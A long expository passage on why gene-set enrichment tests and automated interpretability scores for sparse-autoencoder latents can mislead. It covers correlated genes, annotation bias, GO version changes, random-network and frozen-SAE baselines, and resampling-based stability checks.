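Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 6,000 genes consist of 1,000 blocks of six, and the genes in a block always rise and fall together. A clustering program will keep each block whole, so a module of 48 genes consists of eight blocks. Suppose also that the heat-response term has 96 genes, which make up 16 of the blocks. The hypergeometric formula gives a random module about a 0.0001 chance of containing six or more heat-response genes. But if the program combines eight unrelated blocks, there is a 12% chance that at least one is a heat-response block, which gives the module six or more of these genes. The genes in that block do respond to heat and vary together, but their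 presence is no evidence that the eight blocks belong in one module.

Goeman and Bühlmann measured the effect in simulated data with less extreme correlations. Each dataset had 10,000 genes and 20 people in two groups of ten. The genes formed 100 sets of 100, with the same correlation between every pair of genes in a set and none between sets. No gene differed between the groups, so every significant set was a false positive. The table shows the proportion of sets that were significant at each of three thresholds.

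| Correlation within a set | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.00058 | 0.000006 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.0013 | 0.00004 |
| 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.0070 | 0.0012 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.097 | 0.067 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the false-positive rate is a little over twice the nominal rate when the threshold is 0.05, but 2,400 times the nominal rate when the threshold is 0.00001. Corrections for multiple tests rely on very small thresholds, so they offer little protection.

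Goeman and Bühlmann recommend testing the self-contained hypothesis with people as the sampling unit. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels "patient" and "control", each time recalculating every gene's p-value and counting how many genes in the term pass the significance threshold. The term's p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which this count exceeded the count in the real data. Shuffling only the labels keeps each person's measurements together, which preserves the correlations between genes.

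*Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* reports that shuffling the labels performs poorly with fewer than about seven people per group. Even with seven in each group, there are only 3,432 ways to assign the labels, so no p-value can be lower than about 0.0003. No term could then pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 terms, which requires 0.00005.

CAMERA, a widely used alternative, keeps the competitive hypothesis and adjusts for correlation by a formula. As *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* explains, it multiplies the variance of a set's average score by

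1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of genes in the set and ρ is the average correlation between their scores. Even weak correlations matter in a large set. For 100 genes, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the variance, and a correlation of 0.05 multiplies it by six. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* ran its tests with both of these values and also with correlations estimated from the data. It restricted the sets to measured genes and fixed the release of the annotations, so an analysis that avoids most of these faults is feasible.

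The adjustment can remove real findings. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which a standard analysis had reported both a true and a false gene set. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven but missed the true one in two. Wijesooriya and colleagues note that statisticians still disagree about whether assuming independence is an acceptable simplification.

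Goeman and Bühlmann remark that testing a cluster of genes for GO terms has similar problems. But clusters and biclusters come from unlabeled data, so a researcher has no patient and control labels to shuffle and must randomise something else.

### Ten thousand random brain maps

Neuroscientists encountered a closely related problem when they began combining brain images with atlases of gene expression. They correlate each gene's expression across brain regions with some property of those regions, such as their number of connections. They then average the correlations within each GO category and compare that average with the averages for random groups of genes of equal size.

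Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, became suspicious because studies of very different properties kept reporting the same gene categories. They surveyed 76 analyses of mouse and human brains and found that "chemical synaptic transmission" was significant in 19, for properties ranging from the wiring of the mouse brain to the shrinkage of the cortex in human adolescence.

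To measure how often the method gives false positives, they made 10,000 maps by assigning a random number to each brain region, and analysed each map with a false discovery rate threshold of 0.05. For comparison, they ran the same maps against expression data in which they had shuffled each gene's values separately, which destroys the correlations between genes. Real brain maps are smooth, with similar values in neighbouring regions, so they also tested smooth random maps. A GO category's false-positive rate is the share of random maps for which it came out significant.

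| Expression data | Maps | Mean rate, mouse | Mean rate, human | Highest rate, mouse | Highest rate, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | random | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Real | random | 1.5% | 1.0% | 23% | 25% |
| Real | random and smooth | 2.8% | 2.2% | 37% | 36% |

The mean rate rose more than 500-fold once the genes had their real correlations. At a mean rate of 1.5%, a researcher who tested 1,000 categories would get an average of 15 false positives per map. The false positives were concentrated in certain categories. In the mouse, the category for regulation of synaptic plasticity was significant for 23% of the random maps and the category for learning for 20%, while many others stayed near the reference level.

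Fulcher and colleagues traced the difference to correlation between genes within a category. They compared two categories of the same size. The false-positive rate was 0.07% for zymogen activation, whose genes are weakly correlated, and 13% for regulation of dendritic spine morphogenesis, whose genes are strongly correlated. If a random map resembles the expression of one gene in a tightly correlated category, it will resemble most of the others, and the category's average will be high. A random group of genes contains no such correlations, so its average stays near zero. Genes with roles in the brain tend to have coordinated expression there, which is why the false positives looked like plausible findings about the brain.

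In the published studies, researchers more often reported the categories with higher false-positive rates. This is consistent with a shared bias, but it doesn't prove that any particular result is false. Synaptic genes, for example, might be connected with many properties of the brain.

To fix this, Fulcher and colleagues randomise the map and leave the genes alone. Their test checks whether a category correlates more strongly with the measured map than with random maps. Because the expression data stay intact, a category of tightly correlated genes is compared with its own high baseline. They tried this on 14 real maps of connections and cell densities. Nine of the maps had at least one significant category when the baseline was random genes, one did with random maps, and none did with smooth random maps. For the density of oligodendrocytes, a type of supporting cell, the uncorrected p-value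 of aerobic respiration was 0.0000005 with random genes, 0.01 with random maps and 0.06 with smooth random maps. Twelve of the 14 maps covered the mouse cortex, which the atlas divides into only 38 regions, so the test might also have missed a real association.

Testing against random genes is sometimes stricter than testing against random maps. For the density of inhibitory neurons in the mouse cortex, 149 categories were significant against random maps and only eight against random genes. The density map follows a gradient shared by many genes, so almost any group of genes correlates with it. Many categories therefore correlate with it more strongly than with random maps, but few correlate with it more strongly than random genes do.

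The same approach could work for modules. In the factorisation Y = XBᵀ + error, a module's sample loadings correspond to the brain map. A researcher could replace them with random loadings, take the 50 genes that follow the random pattern most closely, run the enrichment test, and repeat this many times. If the module is more enriched than these groups, the tendency of correlated genes to share annotations is not enough to explain the result. The smooth maps suggest that the random loadings should resemble real ones, for instance by changing gradually over a time series. The more common baseline is weaker. *Landscape of the Dark Transcriptome*, for example, compares its co-expression clusters with 100 sets of clusters of the same sizes whose genes have been shuffled. The real clusters had clearly better p-values, but shuffling removes all the co-expression, so any method that groups correlated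 genes would probably pass.

### Annotations that already contain the answer

Co-expression within a GO category often reflects real biology, since cells tend to regulate genes together when they need them for the same task. But a biclustering algorithm can score well by rediscovering this co-expression, whether or not it has found the right genes or conditions in a new dataset. The test becomes circular when the annotations are based partly on expression data.

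*GINI*, for example, describes a network of fruit fly genes built by comparing images of where each gene is active in the embryo. The developers divided the network for one stage of development into 12 clusters and tested them for enrichment in terms that people had assigned to describe where each gene is active. Eleven of the 12 clusters were enriched, and the exception had only four genes. In one cluster, 92% of the genes were active in the tissue that gives rise to the ventral nerve cord, compared with 8% of all genes. The result confirms that the program can group similar images. But since the terms describe the same property as the images, the enrichment adds no independent evidence that the genes interact.

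The dependence can be harder to see. Skarman, Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *Gene set analysis methods applied to chicken microarray expression data*, predicted annotations for uncharacterised genes from their expression data, and warned that such predictions need careful validation. If predictions like these entered a catalogue, a later test on the same data would partly recover its own input. Annotations can also influence the gene networks used as a second check. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, note that the builders of YeastNet, a network of yeast genes, used GO to tune it, so a module that agrees with both GO and YeastNet has not passed two independent checks.

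GO labels each annotation with a code for its evidence, so a researcher can leave out annotations that rest on expression data and repeat the test. This is worth doing even though GO is a respected catalogue. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* reports that in January 2015, 57% of human gene annotations came from automated methods, without a curator's judgment. These annotations don't necessarily rest on expression data, and dropping them all would leave many genes with none.

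### Well-studied genes

Some genes have hundreds of annotations and others have almost none, partly for biological reasons and partly because of decades of research into a few famous genes. The enrichment test does not account for this difference, because it assumes that every gene in the background is equally likely to be in the module.

Gillis and Pavlidis tested how well annotation counts alone predict gene function. They ranked human genes once, mainly by how many GO terms each gene has, and used that one ranking to predict the members of 10,127 GO groups. The average AUC was 0.90. AUC is the probability that a ranking places a random member of the group above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. They built the ranking from GO, so it can't be used to discover anything new, but it shows that a method can appear to predict gene function well merely by favoring heavily annotated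 genes.

The same illusion can occur in real data. Gillis and Pavlidis ranked genes in a network of human protein interactions only by their number of partners. This ranking predicted GO groups with an average AUC of 0.63, while GeneMANIA, an algorithm that used the whole network, reached 0.70. About two-thirds of GeneMANIA's advantage over guessing was therefore available without knowing which proteins interact. Gillis and Pavlidis then generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its number of partners. One GO group had an AUC of 0.67, which was higher than its AUC in nearly all of the random networks (p < 0.001). Another group had a higher AUC of 0.78 but weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.035), because its genes had many partners and the random networks preserved those numbers.

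A few heavily annotated genes can produce most of a module's significant terms. In *Using predictive specificity to determine when gene set analysis is biologically meaningful*, Ballouz, Pavlidis and Gillis (2016) found that such genes often appear in genomics results, where they lead to unspecific terms and fragile p-values. In the worked example, replacing one of the module's six heat-response genes with an unannotated gene would raise the p-value from 0.00016 to 0.0014. If the lost gene also had 200 other annotations, the p-values of those terms would change as well. In *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis and Gillis (2012) observe that a gene with many functions is more likely to have any given function, but that knowing this is not very helpful.

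Uneven annotation also makes enrichment tests miss real modules. A group of genes that nobody has studied will fail the test no matter how well the genes work together, and a benchmark will count this as a failure of the algorithm.

One way to check for the bias is to compare the module with random groups of genes that are as heavily annotated. Another is to remove the most annotated genes and see whether the term is still enriched. ErmineJ, an enrichment program from Pavlidis's laboratory, includes features for detecting the bias.

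### A catalogue that keeps changing

GO curators constantly add, remove and reorganise terms, so the same module can pass an enrichment test one year and fail it another. *A task-based approach for Gene Ontology evaluation* reports how the p-value for angiogenesis, the growth of new blood vessels, changed between GO editions in a single dataset from glioblastoma, a brain cancer. It was 0.024 with the 2007 edition and about 0.00000001 with the 2012 edition. The newer edition was presumably better here, because glioblastomas are known to grow many blood vessels.

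Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018), in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*, tested 2,573 published gene lists with the edition of GO closest to each list's publication date and again with the January 2018 edition. The average number of significant terms rose from 21 to 110. They then compared the overlap between each list's old and new results with the overlap between results for unrelated lists. Only 53% of the lists had more overlap than 95% of the unrelated pairs. The figure was 71% for lists up to ten years old and 38% for those older than 12 years. Their program uses all annotated genes as its background, so the counts may be too high, but the increase is still large. Stability also depends on what counts as the same result. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* describes earlier work in which results were surprisingly stable if a closely related term could replace a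 missing one.

A benchmark that requires a bicluster to have at least one enriched term becomes easier to pass as the number of significant terms grows. The shares of enriched biclusters that Prelić and colleagues reported are therefore not directly comparable with those of Padilha and Campello, even apart from the difference in datasets. A fair comparison would test all the biclusters against one edition of GO, and readers could repeat it only if the researchers named that edition. Wijesooriya and colleagues found the gene set version reported in 18 of the 235 analyses they audited.

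### What enrichment is still good for

Enrichment tests are still useful for choosing what to investigate next. Jacobson and colleagues argue that researchers should treat enrichment as exploratory and never as a primary finding. If a module has unexpectedly many heat-response genes, a biologist can heat the cells and see whether the module switches on. The experiment then provides the evidence, and a false lead wastes an experiment. This doesn't justify a paper that presents the enriched term as proof that the module exists, or a benchmark that counts enriched modules as correct.

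Enrichment can also help researchers tune an algorithm. When they compare several settings on the same data, the background and the catalogue stay the same, so some of the errors cancel, but differences in list size do not. *OHMM*, for example, presents a model that predicts which genes a certain regulatory protein controls. It added up the negative logarithms of the p-values of the 25 most enriched pathways and found that the total peaked at a probability threshold of 0.5, which selected about 800 genes. It took this as a sign that the model was most accurate near that threshold. But because longer lists tend to get smaller p-values, the peak may fall at a longer list than the most accurate one. Comparing lists of equal length would remove that problem.

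Comparing a method with a good alternative method is also more informative than comparing it with noise. *InCURA*, a 2025 method that clusters genes by the regulatory proteins that can bind near them, uses both a randomised input matrix and ordinary co-expression clusters as baselines. The second baseline is much harder for a biclustering algorithm to beat, because ordinary clusters also benefit from the link between co-expression and annotation. Even a fair comparison is uninformative if nearly every candidate passes, as happened with the knockout data that Nicholls and Wallace used.

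Tuning an algorithm on GO, like picking its best run by GO score, means that GO is no longer an independent check. Pavlidis and Gillis (2013), in their update to *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, consider reliance on GO as a gold standard to be part of the problem in predicting gene function. Reserving some GO terms for the final test would help only partly. *Gene Set Overlap* (2020) found that gene sets share members throughout the databases it examined, so many of the reserved terms would share genes with the terms used for tuning.

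## Scoring descriptions of network features against random baselines

Interpretability researchers have two substitutes for GO. They can take texts that people have labelled for a concept, such as sentiment or programming language, and look for latents that are active on the texts with that label. Or they can have a language model describe each latent and test whether the description predicts when the latent is active. Both methods can give high scores to latents that reveal little about the network. The best evidence of this comes from experiments in which researchers randomized part of the SAE or the entire network.

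### Testing latents against labelled concepts

A concept-dataset test can work like an enrichment test, with documents in place of genes. The documents on which a latent is active correspond to a module, the concept label to a GO term, and the whole labelled collection to the background set. The labels are independent evidence because people assigned them without looking at the SAE. Because the list of concepts is fixed, the researcher can count the tests.

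A more common version is sparse probing. As Korznikov and colleagues describe it, the researcher compares each latent's average activity on texts with and without a concept and selects the latent that best separates them. The researcher then trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the concept from that latent alone. The score is the probe's accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Their concepts included professions, product categories, sentiment, programming languages and news topics. Picking the best latent for a concept is like listing the best GO term for a module, except that there are usually many more latents to choose from than GO terms.

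Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and the documents carry labels for 500 concepts. Testing every pair takes 16,384 × 500 = 8,192,000 tests. If no latent is related to any concept, about 410,000 pairs will still pass at the 5% level, an average of 25 concepts per latent, so practically every latent could get a name. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/8,192,000, or about 0.000000006, which is about 8,000 times stricter than the threshold for one module and 1,000 GO terms.

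Even such a strict threshold offers no protection if the researcher treats every token as a separate observation. Suppose a corpus contains 200 documents of 500 tokens each, and 20 of the documents are about law. A latent responds to a formatting quirk found in only two documents, both of which happen to be about law, and it is active on 100 tokens in each. If the 200 active tokens were independent draws, the probability that all of them came from legal documents would be about 10⁻²⁰⁰. But neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and a format, so they are no more independent than the genes in a co-expressed block. The relevant probability is that two randomly chosen documents are both about law, which is 20/200 × 19/199, or about one in 105.

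The remedy is to shuffle the concept labels among documents, keeping each document's tokens together and moving all its labels as a set so that overlapping concepts still overlap. For each shuffle, the researcher recalculates all 8.2 million matches and records the strongest, as in the Westfall–Young correction. A match in the real data is significant if few shuffles produce one as strong. As with patients and genes, the meaning of the p-value depends on the sampling unit. If many documents come from the same website, it is safer to shuffle whole websites.

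Passing this test shows only that the match would probably recur in new documents. With a million independent documents, a correlation of just 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero, so almost any latent will match something. Even a random direction in activation space can have a repeatable correlation with a concept, because the activations carry information about the concept and some of the thousands of random directions will happen to correlate with it. To find out whether training the SAE contributed anything, a researcher has to compare it with an SAE that is partly random.

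### Descriptions written by a language model

Labelled datasets exist for only a small share of the concepts that a network might represent. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used alternative, which has three steps:

1. They run the network on 10 million tokens of text and record when each latent is active.
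2. They show a language model 40 short passages on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description. One latent, for example, was described as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return.
3. They give the description to a language model along with other passages and ask it to predict the latent's activity.

Researchers score the predictions in several ways. In simulation, the older method, the model predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activity. In detection, the model only has to identify which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Comparing fuzzing and detection scores can reveal that a description is too broad. For example, if a latent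 responds to the word "return" only in financial text, the description "the word 'return'" may do well at fuzzing but worse at detection.

Detection comes closest to an enrichment test, since it measures the overlap between the passages that fit a description and those that activate the latent. Using unseen passages also prevents a description from scoring well just because it fits the original 40 examples. But the language model writes the description after seeing those examples, and no fixed vocabulary limits what it can write. A researcher using GO can correct for the number of terms tested, but free-form descriptions provide no such number. A description can also join several unrelated ideas until it covers the examples.

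The choice of inactive passages matters as much as the background set does for genes. Suppose a description fits 90% of the passages that activate a latent and 10% of those that don't. In a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 0.90. But Paulo and colleagues note that a latent is typically active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a million ordinary passages would include only 100 active ones. The description would fit 90 of those and 99,990 of the others, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the passages it fits would activate the latent. Random inactive passages also make it easy for a broad description to pass. For a latent that responds to fractions, the description "mathematics" will separate active passages from random web text, but it would fail if the inactive passages were also mathematical.

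Scores from different pipelines are hard to compare. Paulo and colleagues found that showing the model that writes the descriptions only the most strongly activating passages makes them precise, but they miss much of the latent's activity. Sampling evenly across activity levels can make them too vague. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices like these are the main source of variance in scores. A low score also doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, but its effect on the output was easier to describe than the text that triggered it, since activating it made Gemma produce words about reputation.

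### Naming random groups of genes

Biologists have also started to use language models to name gene groups, and it is easy to construct a test group of genes that have no common function. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on three kinds of groups: the genes of a GO term, the same groups with half the genes replaced at random, and entirely random genes. The models had to propose a name and a confidence score, where zero meant that the genes were unrelated.

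GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the random groups of genes and gave medium or high confidence to 96% of the real ones. The other four models, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 70B, often named random groups confidently. All five models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But the results show that a plausible name is evidence of a shared function only if the same model reliably declines to name random groups.

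Enrichment tests did worse than GPT-4 on the random groups. They returned at least one significant term for 27% of them, even after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction that should have limited this to about 5%. Ziemann and colleagues found that several popular tools undercount the tests, which could produce such an excess, but Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Enrichment tests assigned Gene Ontology (GO) terms to 229 of 300 gene and protein clusters from real experiments, and GPT-4 named 135. Many of the names fitted poorly. When Hu and colleagues required a Jaccard index of at least 0.2 between a cluster and all the genes associated with its name, 21 of GPT-4's names but only four of the GO terms qualified. For one cluster of 16 proteins, the most significant GO term was negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion, because the cluster contained three of the five genes with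 that annotation. GPT-4 instead named the cluster after a system that marks proteins for destruction and linked all 16 proteins to it, though some of the links were speculative.

Other methods combine a language model with a conventional check. In *Enhancing gene set overrepresentation analysis with large language models*, the model generates a custom database of gene sets for each query, for use in an enrichment test. GeneAgent, a system from the US National Institutes of Health, checks its output against expert-curated databases. Neither approach is available for latents, because a language model's training data includes text about individual genes, but its only information about latent 3,450 of a new SAE comes from the passages it is shown.

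A description pipeline could include a similar control by asking the model to describe passages chosen at random. This would detect a model that finds a theme in anything, but it is a weak baseline for an SAE, because even a meaningless latent selects passages whose activation vectors point in a similar direction, and these will often have something in common. A stricter baseline uses passages selected by latents that are untrained or only partly trained.

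### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the latents' directions stay fixed at random values while the encoder learns as usual. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder weights stay fixed at random values, and training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent becomes active. In the soft-frozen baseline, the directions start random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0).

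These baselines and ordinary SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE, then predicted which passages activated each latent from a set of 50 active and 50 inactive ones. Its average accuracy was 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. In sparse probing, the baseline scored 0.69 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72.

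The last test, causal editing, checks whether changing some latents can alter one fact without altering others. The researcher takes the latents for "Paris", replaces some of their values with those for "Tokyo", and lets the network continue. A good edit changes the network's output for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its output for the language as French. Training selects which latents to replace. The score, which averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, was 0.73 for the baseline and 0.72 for the trained SAE.

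These comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each test. The full results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, are more mixed:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result most undermines the usual interpretation of these scores. An SAE with completely random directions achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary alone can inflate probing scores, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

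The interpretability result is weaker than it looks because the test depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen baseline has a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is a better baseline for this test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Some of these latents had convincing descriptions, however, so a good description of a single latent does not prove that the SAE learned it.

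The soft-frozen directions can also be partly learned. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a learned feature. The closest of 73,728 random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only 0.09 to that feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter minimum similarity to the starting point of 0.95, which limits the similarity to a learned feature to about 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Learning therefore explains part of the baseline's success at editing, but perhaps not most of it.

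The editing scores also need a different reference point. An edit that changes nothing fails to alter the target fact but preserves all the others, so it should score about 0.5. Relative to that score, the frozen decoder retained less than a quarter of the trained SAE's editing ability. In a later layer of Gemma and in a layer of Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One Llama baseline failed to train, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.49 for editing. Similar scores for trained and baseline SAEs in those layers mostly show that the edits had little effect with any SAE.

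Full training usually helps. Across both models and two types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally well. But the advantage is often small, so a probing score of 0.72 is unimpressive on its own, and a new SAE should be judged by its margin over the baselines.

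On the artificial data described earlier, a model could also score well while recovering few of the true features. Even in an easier version, where all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

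### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, and randomised the rest. A third version was the original network before training.

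The control was the trained network with a new random vector as input for each token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated inputs. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were scored by fuzzing and detection. The scores for random networks were much closer to those for trained networks than to those for the control.

The reason is that a random network still carries a lot of information about its input. Suppose the input vectors are sparse combinations of directions, x = Dz, where z holds the few active coefficients. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

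Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the coefficients z are the same, so an SAE may be able to find them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that these can preserve or even strengthen the sparse structure.

Many latents in the random networks were active on a single word. One in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network responded to "trainers", whether it meant coaches or shoes. Its description mentioned people who train others, units of measurement and acronyms, which shows how loosely an unrestricted description can fit. Another responded to "papers". These latents detect something real in the text, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent it.

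### What the baselines keep, and what averages hide

A common reply to such results is that the baselines are not really random. They do keep a good deal of structure, and different baselines keep different parts of it:

| Baseline | Made random | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | latents' directions | trained network, learned encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | most of each direction | trained network, learned encoder, some movement of directions |
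| Frozen encoder | which inputs excite each latent most | trained network, learned thresholds and decoder |
| Random network | network's weights | the text, consistent token identities, a fully trained SAE |
| Random token vectors | network's input | trained weights |

A random baseline that keeps some structure is useful because it shows how much of a result that structure can produce on its own. Fulcher and colleagues kept the correlations between genes intact for this reason. Each baseline supports a different conclusion. If a trained SAE scores no better than one with a frozen encoder, learning when each latent should be active has not improved the score. If latents from a trained network score no better than those from a random one, the score is not evidence that the network learned anything. Neither result shows that the latents are unrelated to the text.

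Another reply is that average scores hide good latents. If 77% of latents scored 0.87, the same as the baseline, and the other 23% scored a perfect 1, the average would be 0.90. A gap of 0.03 could therefore come from thousands of excellent latents or from a tiny improvement in every latent.

Heap and colleagues found evidence for a group of latents that the average description score obscures. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, with zero meaning that the latent responds to only one token. Average entropy rose in later layers of trained networks but not of random ones. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. The trained version also had latents that responded to many tokens but had accurate descriptions. These latents are the best candidates for something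 the network learned.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split within trained networks. It compared latents that reappear in nearly every SAE trained with a new seed to latents that almost never reappear. The recurring group had 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of non-recurring latents and 11% of the descriptions of recurring ones. Descriptions of recurring latents more often mentioned phrases, grammar or meaning.

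This suggests that a latent that responds to one word should have to score higher than single-word latents from a random network, and a latent that responds to many words should have to score higher than random-network latents with similar entropy. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both present their results as criticism of the usual scores, not as proof that SAEs fail.

### SAEs on models of cells and proteins

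GO can be used again when the network is a biological model. A single-cell model takes the expression of thousands of genes as input, so a researcher can find the genes whose expression rises when a latent is active and run an ordinary enrichment test on them, with the model's input genes as the background. Schuster automated the linking of latents to biological concepts for the bone marrow model mentioned earlier. The vocabulary is fixed in this setting, and the annotations existed before the SAE was trained.

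All the problems with enrichment tests also apply here, especially the tendency of co-expressed genes to share annotations, because the model learned from expression data. Schuster also simulated expression data with 20,000 genes and 100 hidden regulators. Individual latents almost perfectly matched single genes and the variables that directly controlled them, but did not match the original regulatory signals further upstream. A latent that merely tracks one gene, like a language model latent for the word "papers", could still pass an enrichment test because the genes that rise with that gene may share its function.

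Researchers have also applied SAEs to protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. If a latent is active on 50 of 6,000 proteins, the test from the worked example applies directly, with GO annotations of proteins instead of genes. But related proteins have similar sequences and often the same annotations, so 50 members of one family are closer to a single observation than to 50. The researcher should therefore shuffle annotations between families and keep each family whole, as with documents in a test on text. Cells from one donor pose the same problem in single-cell data.

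Random baselines are still necessary. A single-cell model with random weights would preserve much of the co-expression in its input, and a protein model with random weights would respond similarly to similar sequences. An SAE trained on either could therefore have many latents with significant GO terms. Only a higher number in the trained model's SAE would suggest that the model had learned more than the structure already in its input.

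## Resampling and rerunning gene-expression analyses

An enrichment test can't help validate a module of genes that nobody has studied, but a researcher can always repeat the analysis and check whether the same module appears again. This tests the module's stability, though genomics researchers use "stability" for three procedures that test different things.

### Three ways to repeat an analysis

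A researcher can rerun an algorithm on the same data with, say, 20 different seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, and compare the modules from each run. If the modules differ, the result depends on where the search started. Matching modules are weaker evidence, because an algorithm that makes no random choices gives the same result every time. In the comparison by Nicholls and Wallace, MultiCluster gave the same answer in every run on the knockout mouse data but had an accuracy of only 0.17 out of 1 on simulated data.

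Resampling the conditions tests whether the result depends on which experiments happened to be in the dataset. A bootstrap draws as many conditions as the original dataset has, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. For the yeast data with 173 conditions, a bootstrap contains about 110 different conditions on average. A subsample draws fewer conditions, often half, without replacement. In both cases, the researcher reruns the algorithm on each new matrix and compares the modules. Repeated measurements of the same culture should stay together in the draw, because they are not independent.

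Resampling can understate the stability of biclusters that cover few conditions, because a resample often omits some of those conditions. A random half of the yeast conditions includes all the conditions of a given three-condition bicluster only 12% of the time, and a bootstrap sample includes them all 25% of the time. An algorithm would therefore look unstable even if it found the bicluster whenever its conditions were present. This problem affects OPSM, whose most significant biclusters in Padilha and Campello's benchmark usually covered two to four conditions.

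The last procedure keeps all the conditions and adds a normally distributed error to every measurement, as *New resampling method for evaluating stability of clusters* describes. Clustering many noisy copies shows whether measurement error could have changed the groups. The amount of noise is hard to choose, as is the size of a subsample. According to von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, too large a change to the data can destroy the structure that the researcher is looking for, while too small a change makes any result look stable.

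### Matching modules between runs

After any of the three procedures, the researcher has to pair up modules from different runs. Module numbers are arbitrary, so module 3 in one run may correspond to module 8 in the next.

Researchers usually measure similarity with the Jaccard index, this time applied to genes instead of GO terms. Modules {A, C, E} and {A, C, F} share two of the four genes they contain between them, so their index is 0.5. For biclusters, researchers can count matrix cells instead. If the first module covers conditions 2, 4 and 5 and the second covers 2, 4 and 6, they share four of the 14 cells they cover between them, and the index drops to 0.29.

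A simple way to compare two runs is to score each module by its best match in the other run and average the scores. This average can hide duplicates. For example, run 1 might return a heat-response module and a ribosome module of ten genes each, while run 2 returns the same two modules plus a copy of the heat-response module with one gene missing.

| Jaccard index | Run 2: heat | Run 2: heat copy | Run 2: ribosome |
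|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: heat | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Run 1: ribosome | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both modules in run 1 have a perfect match, so the average is 1. The average for run 2 is 0.97, because the copy also matches the heat-response module of run 1. Neither score shows that run 2 returned one module twice. One-to-one matching allows each module only one partner, so the copy is left unmatched and scores zero, which lowers the average to 0.67.

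Pairing the most similar modules first doesn't always give the best one-to-one match. Suppose module A₁ has an index of 0.6 with B₁ and 0.5 with B₂, while A₂ has an index of 0.5 with B₁ and zero with B₂. Pairing A₁ with B₁ first leaves only B₂ for A₂, for a total of 0.6, but pairing A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ gives a total of 1. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total. Nicholls and Wallace use it this way, and note that several scores common in biclustering benchmarks do not penalise extra copies.

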